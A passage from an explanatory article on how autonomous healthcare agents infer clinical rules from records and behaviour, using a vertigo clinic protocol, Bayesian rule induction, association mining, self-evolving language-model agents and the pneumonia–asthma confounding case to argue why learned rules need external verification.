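# External verification of learned clinical rules for autonomous agents working with healthcare professionals

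## What a learned clinical rule is and what it means to check one

A learned clinical rule states what clinicians should do in a given situation, and is inferred from data by a computer program rather than written by a person. An autonomous agent is software that chooses and carries out actions itself instead of only giving advice. It has to fit in with the rules of the people it works with, and those rules mostly exist as loosely worded documents and shared habits. The agent can infer many of these rules by observation, but some of those it infers will be wrong. External verification means finding the wrong rules before the agent acts on them.

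In *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024) studied whether simulated agents could learn the rules of a vertigo clinic in Rostov-on-Don, in southern Russia, using the clinic's records from 2016 to 2020. One protocol they describe requires doctors to use three tests to diagnose a dizzy patient. In the Romberg test, the patient stands with feet together and eyes closed while the doctor watches for swaying. In the Hallpike test, the doctor lays the patient back quickly with the head turned and watches the eyes for involuntary movement. The step test is most probably the Fukuda–Unterberger stepping test, in which the patient marches on the spot without seeing and the doctor notes whether the body turns.

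Suppose the clinic now installs an agent that orders the tests for each visit, and nobody gives it the protocol. It infers the rule by counting which tests go with which patients, using old records and watching the doctors at work. If it concludes that a fourth test is compulsory, somebody will probably complain within days, because the extra test takes time. The error is harder to notice if the agent concludes that two tests are enough, because the visits get shorter and the paperwork looks normal. A chief physician who happened to read the charts closely might notice the missing test, but it is not obvious who else would.

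### What clinicians do and what they ought to do

Research on social rules distinguishes descriptive norms from prescriptive norms, and the agent in Rostov has to do the same. A descriptive norm is what the clinicians in a group tend to do, while a prescriptive norm is what they ought to do. A learned clinical rule is an agent's guess at a prescriptive norm, and the agent usually has to base that guess on evidence about the descriptive one.

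What clinicians usually do can differ greatly from what they should do, even in the treatment of dizziness. In *Diagnostic and therapy gaps in BPPV care*, Tahtis, Beddard and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of 128 patients at a London hospital trust from June to December 2022. Staff had diagnosed, tested for or considered benign paroxysmal positional vertigo (BPPV) in all of them. BPPV is a common condition in which loose crystals in the inner ear cause short spells of spinning. Staff sent 92 of the 128 patients (72%) for a scan of the head or its blood vessels, but documented a Hallpike test for only 36 (28%). An agent that assumed the most common practice was the correct one would conclude that it should order the scan and treat the Hallpike test as optional.

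Expert guidance contradicts this. *Posterior Circulation Stroke in Patients With Dizziness* says doctors should use the Hallpike test when changes of position bring on the dizziness and the eyes are otherwise steady. *A Prospective Multi‐Center Implementation Study to Improve the Diagnosis and Treatment of BPPV* adds that simple bedside tests remove the need for advanced imaging. Not all of the London patients needed the test, and many had vascular risk factors that made a scan a reasonable precaution. But 58 of them went home with a diagnosis of BPPV, so at least 22 were given that diagnosis with no Hallpike test on record.

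The Rostov rule shows how easily a common practice can be written as a duty. On the advice of the experts who supplied the data, Li and colleagues identified the combination of three tests as the clinic's most common practice, then wrote that doctors "must" follow it. They also report that the clinic enforces its prescriptive norms through internal protocols, so the "must" may well be right. But the evidence for it is the experts' testimony, because a count of tests can't show that they are required.

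Even correct clinical requirements differ in how binding they are. Li and colleagues distinguish protocols, which set standardized procedures, from clinical recommendations, which are flexible suggestions drawn from current evidence, and from medical standards, which governments or other bodies set and which carry legal force. The distinction is useful, but the same label can carry different legal force in different countries. In October 2025 the Belarusian health ministry approved a clinical protocol for vestibular disorders by decree (Министерство здравоохранения Республики Беларусь, *Об утверждении клинического протокола*, 2025), so there a "protocol" is itself a legal act. Germany has both binding directives, whose breach may bring a penalty, and guidelines, which *Implementation of study results in guidelines and adherence to guidelines* describes as "corridors of action" that a doctor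 may leave but would be wise to write down why. *Fluoroquinolone Prescribing in Primary Care* explains that Italian law obliges professionals to comply with guideline recommendations, subject to the circumstances of the individual case.

In Russia, care in line with clinical recommendations became mandatory on 1 January 2025, after the Rostov doctors had made their records. *Tatarstan doctors concerned about transition to clinical recommendations* (Realnoe Vremya) reports that some doctors in Kazan were ready to resign over the possible liability. The health ministry's order, *Об утверждении порядка применения клинических рекомендаций* (Минздрав России, 2025), is milder than that reaction suggests. Clinics must ensure that their staff base treatment on the recommendations, but the treating doctor chooses how to examine and treat each patient, and federal inspections of the quality of care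 do not cover compliance. An agent trained on records from 2016 to 2020 could not learn any of this from them.

### A rule as a yes/no function

To reason about rules at all, an agent needs them in a form it can compute with. Li and colleagues treat a rule as a function *N* that takes a stretch of behaviour *o* and returns one of two values:

*N*(*o*) = 1 if *o* complies with the rule, and 0 if it does not.

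The stretch of behaviour has four parts, *o* = (*h*, *s*, *a*, *s′*): the history *h* of earlier states and actions, the present state *s*, the action *a*, and the state *s′* that results. In logical notation, with *x* standing for any person in the clinic, the three-test rule reads:

*N*₁: for all *x*, Role(*x*, Doctor) ⇒ Uses(*x*, {Romberg, Hallpike, StepTest}).

A doctor scores 1 for performing all three tests and 0 for stopping after two. A receptionist who tests nobody also scores 1, because the rule applies only to doctors and everyone else complies trivially.

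The formula doesn't specify a patient or a deadline, so a doctor who has just finished the Romberg test and is about to begin the Hallpike scores 0, though nothing has gone wrong. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024), which Li and colleagues build on, gives each obligation a precondition that triggers it, a postcondition that discharges it, and a time limit. In one of its examples, set in a simulated village, an agent in the role of cleaner must clean the river within 20 steps of it becoming more than 30% polluted. The paper also reverses the coding, using 1 for a violation. In this form, the three-test rule would have as its precondition that a doctor begins to examine a patient with vertigo, as its postcondition that all three results are in the record, and as its time limit the end of the visit.

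Exceptions need the same care. The physiotherapists in the London study did not attempt the Hallpike test on patients with an unstable neck. Under *N*₁ as it stands, a doctor who skips the test for such a patient breaks the rule. Either someone must add the exception to the precondition, or the agent must learn it from rare cases.

A rule can have the yes/no form and still make no sense. Li and colleagues mixed alternatives in with the clinic's real protocols, and one of these, though as well formed a function as *N*₁, requires chief doctors to perform the step test whenever the number of the time step is prime.

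### Sparse and noisy evidence

Li and colleagues say that an agent must infer such rules from sparse and noisy data. Sparse means that there are few observations for any given role and situation. In an earlier paper on the same clinic, *Modelling of practice sharing in complex distributed healthcare system*, Li, Petruchik and colleagues counted how often each of ten neurologists used each of 125 diagnostic items. One doctor had 18,024 recorded uses and another had 538. The 538 include 166 Romberg tests, so they represent roughly 170 patients over up to five years. If those patients are divided by type of vertigo, age and whether they had come before, many of the groups will contain only a few people or none.

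Noisy means that what clinicians did, or what the record shows them doing, departs from the rule they were following. The published figures for Rostov allow a rough test of this. A neurologist whom the earlier paper labels Doctor C logged 585 test uses, of which 41.5% (243) were Romberg and 34.9% (204) were Hallpike. The other 123 items, including the step test, account for the remaining 138 uses. If each patient had each test at most once, at least 105 of the 243 patients with a Romberg test have no step test on record. Doctor C may have skipped it, may have had good reasons to omit it in many of these cases, or may have done it without recording it. An agent that learned mainly from Doctor C could reasonably conclude that the step test is optional.

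The second part of the London study shows how noisy the data can be even when everyone knows the rule. The trust trained ten physiotherapists and had them offer the Hallpike test to patients aged 65 or over who came to the emergency department after a fall. Of 102 patients, 63 (62%) completed it. Tahtis and colleagues list the reasons for the other 39: no bed was free (13), the patient declined (2), or the patient was confused (8), in pain (6), unable to tolerate the test (6), nauseous (2), drunk (1) or drowsy (1). The team could recover complete records for only 79 of the 102. An agent reading those records without the reasons could not tell whether staff had a firm rule but met many obstacles, or only a weak preference for the test.

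### What makes a check external

An external check tests a learned rule against something other than the data and reasoning that produced it. It can draw on the written protocol, the head of the clinic, a national guideline or the patients' later health, all of which lie outside the records. Asking the agent how confident it is, rerunning the inference, and getting a second agent trained on the same records to agree are not external checks. Testing the rule on a held-back fifth of the records is better because it exposes flukes, but it still relies on the same records, and Doctor C's missing step tests would affect both portions.

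Li and colleagues added what they call external regulation to their system because inference alone could settle on useless rules. They regard it as a stopgap and would like agents eventually to infer correct protocols without it. That hope looks optimistic for medicine. If every doctor in a clinic shares a habit, the records will look much the same whether the habit is a duty or a convenience, so better inference from those records cannot determine which it is.

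A check can answer two separate questions: whether the learned rule matches the one the clinic follows or intends (fidelity), and whether following the rule is good for patients (clinical validity). The head of the clinic can settle the first question in a minute but may be wrong about the second.

The three-test rule can be learned faithfully and still be of doubtful validity. An agent that learned it exactly would reproduce the protocol, including the stepping test. *Test-re-test reliability and dynamics of the Fukuda–Unterberger stepping test* (Hemm, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reports that several studies found the test often misses inner-ear disorders or signals them where there are none, and that some researchers advise against using it for screening. The paper's own 24 healthy volunteers, marching blindfolded for a minute, turned 58 degrees on average in fewer than 100 steps. Fukuda's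 original threshold for suspecting disease was 45 degrees after 100 steps. However, a Brazilian expert forum strongly recommends the test for dizzy patients, especially in acute illness, though it grades the evidence only at level C and calls the results inconclusive in chronic cases (*Otoneurological evaluation*). The test takes a minute and does little harm, so a clinic might reasonably keep it, but the agent's agreement with the protocol, however close, is not evidence that the test is valid or invalid.

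The opposite failure would occur if the agent inferred a duty to perform HINTS on every patient with continuous vertigo and involuntary eye movements. HINTS is a set of three eye-movement checks that helps to tell a stroke from an inner-ear disorder. It is good practice when trained clinicians perform it, and *Posterior Circulation Stroke in Patients With Dizziness* endorses it for emergency departments, but it is not part of the three-test protocol in Rostov. The agent would order examinations that its colleagues do not expect and may not be trained to interpret, and it would treat those colleagues as breaking a rule when they followed their own protocol. The rule would pass a comparison with the medical literature, so only someone who knows the clinic would reject it.

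The importance of these checks depends on what the software does with a rule. Hospitals have long used clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians patient-specific alerts, reminders or recommendations. If such a program has a wrong rule, it makes a wrong suggestion, which a clinician can still reject. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, hold that decision support has to preserve the clinician's review and final authority. They count a system as an agent if, for instance, it works in several steps, calls on outside tools or keeps a memory of the task, which can include programs that only advise. For verification, the important distinction is whether the software only advises or also acts. Once the software itself orders or omits a test, a learned rule can affect a patient without anyone having looked at it, so the review that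 a doctor would have given each suggestion has to happen somewhere else. Xu and colleagues find that clinics have so far adopted agents less than many other fields have, partly because of such worries about oversight.

That review can start with agents trying the rule in a practice environment. Reviewers then compare it with guidelines, and analysts replay it on past records. Next, the agent runs silently alongside the staff, and then the hospital releases it in stages under clinicians' review. Staff keep re-checking the rule for as long as it is in use.

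## How an agent infers rules from what clinicians do

A program can infer rules from the behaviour it observes using Bayesian rule induction. It starts with a list of possible rules, assigns each one a probability of being correct, and raises or lowers that probability as it observes what people do. Oldenburg and Tan set out the method for simulated agents, and Li and colleagues adapted it to the Rostov clinic. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, so it is fairly easy to see where wrong rules come from.

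### The candidate rules and the starting belief

The agent chooses among candidate rules from a fixed list, which its designers generate beforehand by combining conditions, thresholds and actions. Oldenburg and Tan drew up 68 candidates, 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations, for a simulated world in which agents eat apples, own land and share a river that gets dirty. Much of the list consists of variations on the same rule. For example, 21 entries oblige one of three roles to clean the river, at seven levels of dirt from 30% to 60%. Other entries make no sense as rules, such as a ban on moving while facing north.

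The agent can never learn a true rule that is missing from the list. If the people who drew up a clinic's list didn't think of unstable necks, an agent could watch clinicians for years without learning that exception to the Hallpike test.

Every candidate starts with the same low probability:

*P*⁰(*ν*) = 0.05

Here *ν* (nu) is one candidate rule, and the superscript counts the observations so far. The low value means the agent assumes there is no rule until it sees evidence of one. The uniform value means the agent initially treats all candidates as equally plausible, even absurd ones. In the Rostov version, the duty to perform the step test at prime-numbered moments starts with the same value as the three-test protocol.

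The probability refers to a precise event:

*P*⁰(*ν*) = *P*( (1/*HM*) Σₜ Σⱼ [1 − *ν*(*h*ⱼₜ)] ≥ 1 − *ε* )

*H* is the number of time steps, *M* the number of agents, and *h*ⱼₜ the history of agent *j* up to step *t*. As before, *ν* returns 1 for a violation and 0 for compliance. The left side of the inequality is the share of cases, across all agents and time steps, that comply, and *ε* is the highest violation rate at which the group still counts as compliant. In this model, a rule is "in force" if nearly everyone complies nearly all the time, which is the definition of a descriptive norm. A rule to use all three tests would therefore be in force in a clinic where every doctor used them out of habit.

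To get closer to what clinicians ought to do, the agent assumes that they share one set of rules and follow them while otherwise pursuing their own interests. Behaviour that goes against a person's own interests is then evidence of a rule. A doctor who spends an extra minute on a stepping test gives the agent stronger evidence than one who does whatever is quickest. But this works only if the agent is right about the doctor's interests. If the clinic bills by the test, money may explain the extra test without any rule.

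### From an action to a belief

To learn from an action, the agent has to estimate how likely people would be to take it if a given rule held. It first computes the value of each action *a* in a state *s*:

*Q*(*s*, *a* | *ν*) = Σ *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) [ *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′* | *ν*) + *γV*(*s′* | *ν*) ], summed over every possible next state *s′*

*T* is the probability that the action leads to *s′*. *R* is the immediate reward, minus a penalty if the action breaks *ν*. *V* is the value of the best action available from *s′*. The discount factor *γ*, which Oldenburg and Tan set at 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. In their world, an apple is worth 1, each action reduces the reward by 0.01, and breaking a prohibition reduces it by 1. Obligations need a separate planning mode. Once an obligation's triggering condition holds, the agent makes fulfilling it the goal, receives a reward of 1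 for doing so, and then returns to collecting apples.

People don't always take the best action, so the agent turns values into probabilities with the Boltzmann formula:

*π*(*a* | *s*, *ν*) = exp *Q*(*s*, *a* | *ν*) / Σ exp *Q*(*s*, *b* | *ν*), summed over every available action *b*

A more valuable action is more probable, but a worse one remains possible. (The general formula divides *Q* by a "temperature" that controls how erratic people are, here set to 1.) When the agent sees somebody take action *a*, it updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

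*P*ᵗ⁺¹(*ν*) ∝ *π*(*a* | *s*, *ν*) *P*ᵗ(*ν*)

The sign ∝ means that the agent rescales the result so that the probabilities of the rule holding and not holding add up to 1.

Strictly, the agent should weigh whole combinations of rules, because several may be in force at once. With 68 candidates there are 2⁶⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10²⁰. Oldenburg and Tan avoid this with a mean-field approximation, which treats the rules as independent and updates each one separately, as if it were the only rule in force. That reduces the work to 68 small updates per observation, but it can give several candidates full credit for the same action.

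### Nine sightings

Take the three-test rule, and suppose that a doctor uses all three tests with probability 0.8 if the rule holds and 0.4 if it does not. (The Boltzmann formula gives these figures if the full set is worth 1.39 more than stopping short when the rule holds, and 0.41 less when it does not.) The prior of 1 in 20 corresponds to odds of 1 to 19. Each sighting of a full set multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.4 = 2, so after *n* sightings:

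odds = 2ⁿ / 19

One sighting raises the belief from 0.05 to just under 0.10, and eight raise it to 0.93. The ninth raises it to 0.96, past the threshold of 0.95 at which Oldenburg and Tan's agents accept a rule. A visit with a test missing lowers the belief by multiplying the odds by 0.2/0.6, or one third. One such visit after the ninth sighting would lower the belief to 0.90, and the agent would need two more sightings to pass the threshold again. If the rule holds, the agent will accept it after fewer than 20 visits on average.

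If the probabilities are right and the visits are independent, a false rule will seldom reach a high probability by chance. Its probability can rise from 0.05 to 0.95 only if the evidence favours it by 361 to 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance of this happening is at most 1 in 361, however long the agent watches.

But doctors who work together are not independent. Suppose that one senior neurologist likes to order the full set of tests and eight juniors copy the routine. The juniors would do the same with or without a rule, so watching them should not change the odds, and the agent's belief after nine sightings should still be just under 0.10. The update has no term for copying, so it doubles the odds nine times and arrives at 0.96, as it would for nine doctors who each followed a protocol.

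Copying among clinicians is a realistic worry for Rostov. Li and colleagues count 17 practice-sharing activities among the ten neurologists over the five years, during which the chief and assistant physicians became more alike in how wide a range of diagnostic methods they used. An agent would need to know who had learned from whom to correct for copying, and it can't get that from a count of tests.

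### Acting on an uncertain rule

Oldenburg and Tan give their agents two ways to act on beliefs. An agent that uses a threshold obeys every rule whose probability is at least 0.95 and ignores the rest. An agent that samples draws a random set of rules, including each rule with its current probability, obeys that set for 10 or 15 steps, and then draws again. With 68 candidate rules at a probability of 0.05 each, a new agent that samples starts by obeying three or four rules chosen at random.

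Sampling helps a group of agents explore, but Oldenburg and Tan suggest thresholds for settings where violations have serious consequences. Thresholds seem better for a clinic, because an agent that samples would try out improbable rules on patients.

### What the simulated newcomer got wrong

In the main learning experiment, three experienced agents followed up to five rules while a newcomer watched everything they did. The full set had two prohibitions, including one against taking apples from others' land, and three obligations, including the cleaner's duty to clean the river and the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. Each condition had 13 runs of 300 steps. The newcomer learned most of the five rules within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learn habits by trial and error need millions.

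Oldenburg and Tan measured the newcomer's recall (the share of real rules it accepted) and precision (the share of its accepted rules that were real).

| Steps watched | One rule in force (precision / recall) | Three rules | Five rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.15 / 0.09 | 0.24 / 0.37 | 0.47 / 0.25 |
| 150 | 0.08 / 0.40 | 0.21 / 0.63 | 0.43 / 0.57 |
| 225 | 0.06 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.77 | 0.34 / 0.79 |
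| 300 | 0.06 / 0.57 | 0.18 / 0.83 | 0.32 / 0.83 |

With five rules in force, the newcomer learned 83% of them, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real, which is about four real rules and nine false ones. The averages imply roughly nine to eleven false rules whether one, three or five real ones were in force. Precision also fell the longer the newcomer watched, because it picked up false rules faster than real ones.

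Chance can't explain these errors. If the model of behaviour were right, the agent would accept at least one false rule by chance in fewer than one run in five. The errors must come from the assumptions, and Oldenburg and Tan trace several of them by inspecting individual runs.

Some false rules are about situations that the agents avoided by accident. Because the cleaner cleaned regularly, the river was rarely more than 55% dirty, and the newcomer concluded that nobody may move when it is that dirty. This probably happened because an agent that believed in such a ban would also want a clean river, so each act of cleaning was weak evidence for the ban. A clinic could produce the same error. If reception sends all children to another hospital, an agent will never see a neurologist examine a child, and may infer that examining children is forbidden.

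Other false rules overlap logically with real ones. A duty to clean the river when dirt exceeds 30% entails a duty to clean it when dirt exceeds 40%, so the same act of cleaning supports both. A full Bayesian calculation would let the real rule "explain away" the evidence for its neighbours, but the mean-field approximation cannot do this because it updates each candidate alone. Some of these extra rules are merely redundant, so a precision of 0.32 looks worse than it is. An agent that has learned the three-test rule loses nothing by also believing that doctors must use the Romberg test, although if the clinic abolishes the protocol, someone will have to find and delete every fragment. Overlap does more damage when the false rule is stricter than the real one. If the real rule protects apples with fewer than two others nearby, many of the same observations fit a rule that protects those with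 fewer than three, and the agent may adopt that rule too.

The newcomer could also miss a real rule because it was hard to follow. The farmer had a duty to pay the cleaner in apples, but had to run after it to do so and often failed. The newcomer took these failures as a sign that there was no duty, and after 300 steps its belief in the duty averaged only 0.4. An agent watching the London physiotherapists could easily make the same mistake about the Hallpike test. Oldenburg and Tan conclude that a better learner would have to distinguish trying and failing from not trying.

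Rules that apply to only one role were also passed on less reliably. In a further experiment, agents died and were replaced by "children" with no knowledge of the rules. A prohibition that applied to everyone survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Obligations tied to a role sometimes disappeared even with lifetimes of 600 steps, partly because each child had only its parent to learn from, and partly because agents that sampled would often drop a duty halfway through. Similarly, an agent in a clinic with a single chief physician has only one person from whom to learn that role's duties.

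Finally, Oldenburg and Tan put three learners together with no experienced agents and no rules. The learners still converged on shared rules, many of which served no purpose. One was a ban on moving while facing east. The paper lists its frequency as 0.46%, but with 13 runs this is most probably a share of 0.46, or 6 of the 13 runs. Oldenburg and Tan attribute the persistence of pointless rules to the built-in penalty for breaking any rule that an agent believes in. Such a rule can start through sampling, when one agent tries the ban for 15 steps. The others see it standing still, raise their belief in the ban, and become more likely to try it themselves. A hospital is most at risk of agents adopting pointless rules where several agents learn from each other's behaviour as well as from the staff's.

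Despite these faults, the method's results are easier to check because each learned rule is a short logical statement with a condition, an action and a deadline. Once someone has put the symbols into words, a clinician can read the rule and say if it is wrong.

### Patterns in orders

Hospitals have much larger stores of evidence in their electronic records, and the oldest way to extract rules from them comes from supermarkets. An association rule has the form *X* → *Y*, where *X* and *Y* are sets of items with nothing in common. *Integrating unified medical language system and association mining techniques into relevance feedback* gives the example {cheese, milk} → {eggs}: customers who buy the first two are likely to buy the third. For tests or drugs, three numbers describe such a rule:

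support = share of visits that contain both *X* and *Y*

confidence = share of the visits with *X* that also contain *Y*

lift = confidence / share of all visits that contain *Y*

A rule can have high confidence simply because its outcome is common, and lift corrects for this. In the London records, 72% of the dizzy patients went for a scan, so "scan" would follow almost any other item with a confidence of around 72%. A lift close to 1 shows that the other item makes little or no difference.

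*Data mining in clinical big data* describes a two-step search in which the program lists all the frequent sets of items, then builds rules from them. The usual algorithm, Apriori, saves work by skipping any set with a rare part, since such a set cannot be frequent. It still produces far more rules than are useful. *Would you like to add a weight after this blood pressure, doctor?*, a study of which screening items family doctors record together, lists 714 rules and a pruned set of 33. Séverac, Sauleau and colleagues (2015), in *Non-redundant association rules between diseases and medications*, used the technique on a year of hospital admissions to link drugs to the diseases they treat.

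A person can read an association rule at a glance, but the rule describes only frequency. It has no equivalent of Oldenburg and Tan's assumption about self-interest, so whoever uses the rule has to decide whether to infer "doctors must order *Y*" from "doctors who order *X* usually order *Y*".

Neural networks can predict orders better than ready-made lists can, but they are less readable. *ClinicNet* (Wang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained on the records of 57,624 patients from 2008 to 2014. Of the orders it predicted, 32% matched what the clinician ordered, compared with 15% for the hospital's own order sets (standard bundles of orders for a given problem). Both found just under half of the orders clinicians placed. What the network learned is spread over its numerical weights, so a reviewer cannot read through its rules and reject the bad ones. The score also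 measures only agreement with clinicians, so a network that copied their every order, including those that reflect bad habits, would score perfectly.

### Limits inferred from treatment choices

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning looks for rules in what clinicians refrain from doing. Reinforcement learning finds the course of action that earns the most reward, which in medicine usually stands for the patient's condition. A constrained version also keeps some measure of risk, the "cost", below a limit. The inverse version starts from records of expert treatment and works backwards to the cost. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, begin from this formula for how probable the records are under a given constraint:

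*p*(*D* | *C*) = (1/*Z*ᴺ) ∏ exp[*R*(*τ*ᵢ)] · *I*(*τ*ᵢ), multiplied over the *N* recorded treatments

*D* is the set of records and *C* the constraint. Each *τ*ᵢ is one patient's sequence of conditions and doses, and *R* is its total reward. *I* is 1 if the sequence respects the constraint and 0 if it does not. *Z* adds up the same quantity over every permitted sequence, recorded or not, so that the probabilities sum to 1. A constraint that rules out high-reward treatments no doctor chose makes *Z* smaller and the records more probable. The method therefore favours the tightest constraint that still allows what the doctors did, which can wrongly rule out a dose that nobody happened to need.

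In practice, a neural network outputs a value between 0 and 1 in place of *I*, and the cost is 1 minus that value. Fang and colleagues used a network that takes the patient's whole history as input. They trained it on records of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and on artificial "violations" generated by a second model set to target unrealistically high rewards.

The tests concerned vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors gave more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, a level the paper associates with higher mortality, in 2.27% of cases. An existing program without the learned constraint recommended such doses in 7.44% of cases. With the constraint, the figure fell to zero, and the highest recommended dose was 0.11, near the bottom of the paper's typical range of 0.1 to 0.2. The new program is therefore stricter than the doctors it learned from, and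 the records can't show whether their high doses were mistakes or whether those patients needed more.

Fang and colleagues also found that patients with a higher learned cost died more often, and took this as a sign that the cost reflects the quality of decisions. The cost may instead reflect how ill the patients were, since it also rises with standard measures of severity. A reviewer can plot the cost against one measurement at a time and see which moments in a patient's history contributed most to it. But the rule itself is a function inside a network, so nobody can read it as an instruction.

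### Admitting ignorance and asking an expert

A single probability hides the difference between having no evidence and having evidence against a rule. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, attach an interval [*α*, *β*] to each rule instead. The lower end *α* is the support for the rule, and *β* is 1 minus the support against it. The interval narrows as evidence comes in, and an agent that has seen nothing relevant reports [0, 1]. The method needs no prior. Each new observation *d* shifts both ends by a weighted average, so for the lower end:

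*α*(new) = *p*₁ · *α*(old) + *p*₂ · *α*(given *d*), with *p*₁ + *p*₂ = 1

Each rule is a readable statement of what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted in a named setting, and the width of its interval shows a reviewer how much evidence supports it.

A narrow interval can still be wrong. Sarathy and colleagues gave two simulated agents people's judgements about what is permitted in a library and in a boardroom. Of the people asked, 42% thought talking is permitted in a library. The agent that always knew which room it was in estimated this share at [0.27, 0.64]. The other agent was unsure which room it was in when near the door, so it counted some boardroom observations towards the library. Its estimate was [0.57, 0.78], which is narrower but excludes 42%. An agent that confuses emergency patients with outpatients could become more certain of a wrong rule in the same way.

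Another option is to ask a person about a few well-chosen cases. Fratrič, Mohajeri Parizi and colleagues (2023), in *Do agents dream of abiding by the rules?*, designed a system that does this for unwritten legal rules, such as those on tax avoidance. A simulated agent searches for the most profitable behaviour that the written rules allow, and the program generates variations on it. An expert labels the few variations whose classification is most uncertain, and the program extends those labels to similar cases. It then searches for a formal expression that covers as many forbidden cases and as few permitted ones as possible.

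In a test on a grid of 64 squares, three rounds of five questions were enough to mark out most of the forbidden area. The test favoured the method, because the designers already knew that the right shape for the rule was a rectangle. Fratrič and colleagues also point out that changing one step can make a forbidden sequence acceptable, so it is risky to extend labels to similar cases. In the vertigo clinic, the rule may allow one visit and forbid another that differs only in one Hallpike test. But the method does include some external checking, because the expert's answers come from outside the behavioural data and the expert can inspect the finished expression and reject it.

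### Lessons that language models write for themselves

Since 2025, much of the work on medical agents has used large language models, which can write their rules in ordinary sentences. *EvoClinician* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that diagnoses simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. After each case, a second model grades every step for how much it revealed and what it cost, and a third turns the grades into short rules that it adds to the agent's instructions. One such rule is to ask every patient with a lump on the scalp whether they were born with it. When the list of rules reaches its maximum length, the program merges or deletes those the grader has cited least.

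On 915 published cases, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the underlying model, this raised the average diagnostic grade from 48.2 to 59.8 out of 100 and slightly lowered the cost of testing. But a single case can be enough to create a rule, whereas the Bayesian agent needed nine sightings. The rules are also based on the agent's own results, as graded by another model, rather than on clinicians' behaviour. The simulated patients invent plausible answers when the case report lacks the information. He and colleagues warn that noisy or biased grading can shift the agent's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict.

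A filter can remove some bad lessons. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management*, note that a lesson drawn from one case can be wrong, and they use a small model to filter the lessons their agent, HealthJev, keeps. HealthJev improved on all six test tasks. But the filter accepted 81.8% of the lessons, and on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad lessons, it matched the reference labels only 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

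*SAGEAgent* (2026) describes an agent that evaluates its written rules after they enter use. The agent decides whether to gather more data on a patient before predicting survival, records whether it followed each rule, and drops rules that consistently lead to poor outcomes. *MediSkill-Evo* (2026) sorts lessons by their role in the care process and applies different validation rules to each type before release, but explicitly does not claim independent clinical safety.

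*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a review, defines such agents by a closed loop in which the agent produces its own feedback signal, changes itself in response, and judges whether the change worked. The review presents this as an advantage because expert labels are scarce and expensive, but it is also why these agents need external checks. The possible signals it lists include patients' outcomes and conformity with guidelines, and an agent that used those would at least test its lessons against something other than its own judgement.

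Written lessons are the easiest learned rules to read, though there may be thousands of them, and phrases like "consider imaging early" can be interpreted in different ways. Not everything these agents learn is written down. KeAi's *Toward "Vibe Medicine"* (2026), a publisher's announcement, describes a system called VIBEMed that responds to clinical feedback by changing its memory, underlying model and code. A clinician can read the memory and a programmer can read the code, but a change to the model's weights is visible only in how the system behaves.

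## Why a wrong rule does more harm in medicine

In Oldenburg and Tan's simulated world, an agent that wrongly believes it must not walk east collects fewer apples, and the researchers can run the simulation again. A wrong rule in a hospital can injure or kill someone, and can be harder to spot because the records an agent learns from can make a dangerous rule look safe.

### Good treatment can hide a danger

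The best-known example comes from a 1990s US project that tested whether computer models could identify pneumonia patients who could safely be treated at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals, 11% of whom died in hospital. Each model predicted survival from up to 46 facts about the patient, such as age, other illnesses and early test results. Home treatment costs less and is usually more comfortable. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), it is also safer for low-risk patients because hospitals are dangerous, particularly for people with weak immune systems.

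One of the methods wrote its findings as if-then rules. On one of the project's datasets it produced this:

HasAsthma(*x*) ⇒ LowerRisk(*x*)

According to the rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The project's doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, but when the researchers asked them about the rule, they said the pattern was probably real. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) gives their explanation. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals treat them as high-risk patients from the start. Most of those in the data had gone straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general.

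The trouble is that the records answer a different question from the one the hospital is asking:

what the records show: *P*(death | asthma, the care doctors chose)

what the decision needs: *P*(death | asthma, sent home)

Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of asthmatic patients die if treated in intensive care and 20% die if sent home. If they all went to intensive care, their recorded death rate would be 5%, well below the average of 11%. A program that learned from these records that asthmatic patients are low risk would send the next one home without the intensive care that kept the death rate low, raising that patient's risk of death from 5% to 20%.

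Cooper and colleagues knew that their data had this gap, since it included only hospital patients. They stated their assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This assumption fails for patients with asthma. A trial that sent patients home at random would have tested it directly, but they considered such a trial unethical because some severely ill people would have been sent home.

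Testing the rule on held-back records would not have exposed the error either. The asthmatic patients in those records had received the same intensive care, so a model that rated them as low-risk would have predicted their survival more accurately. The project's most accurate model, a neural network, had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.) The researchers still decided against using the network on patients because, although they knew how to correct it for asthma, they could not see what else it had learned.

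Later work suggests that they were right to worry. Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on the same 14,199 patients. It adds up a separate contribution from each finding *x*ⱼ, plus contributions from a few pairs of findings:

log-odds of death = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

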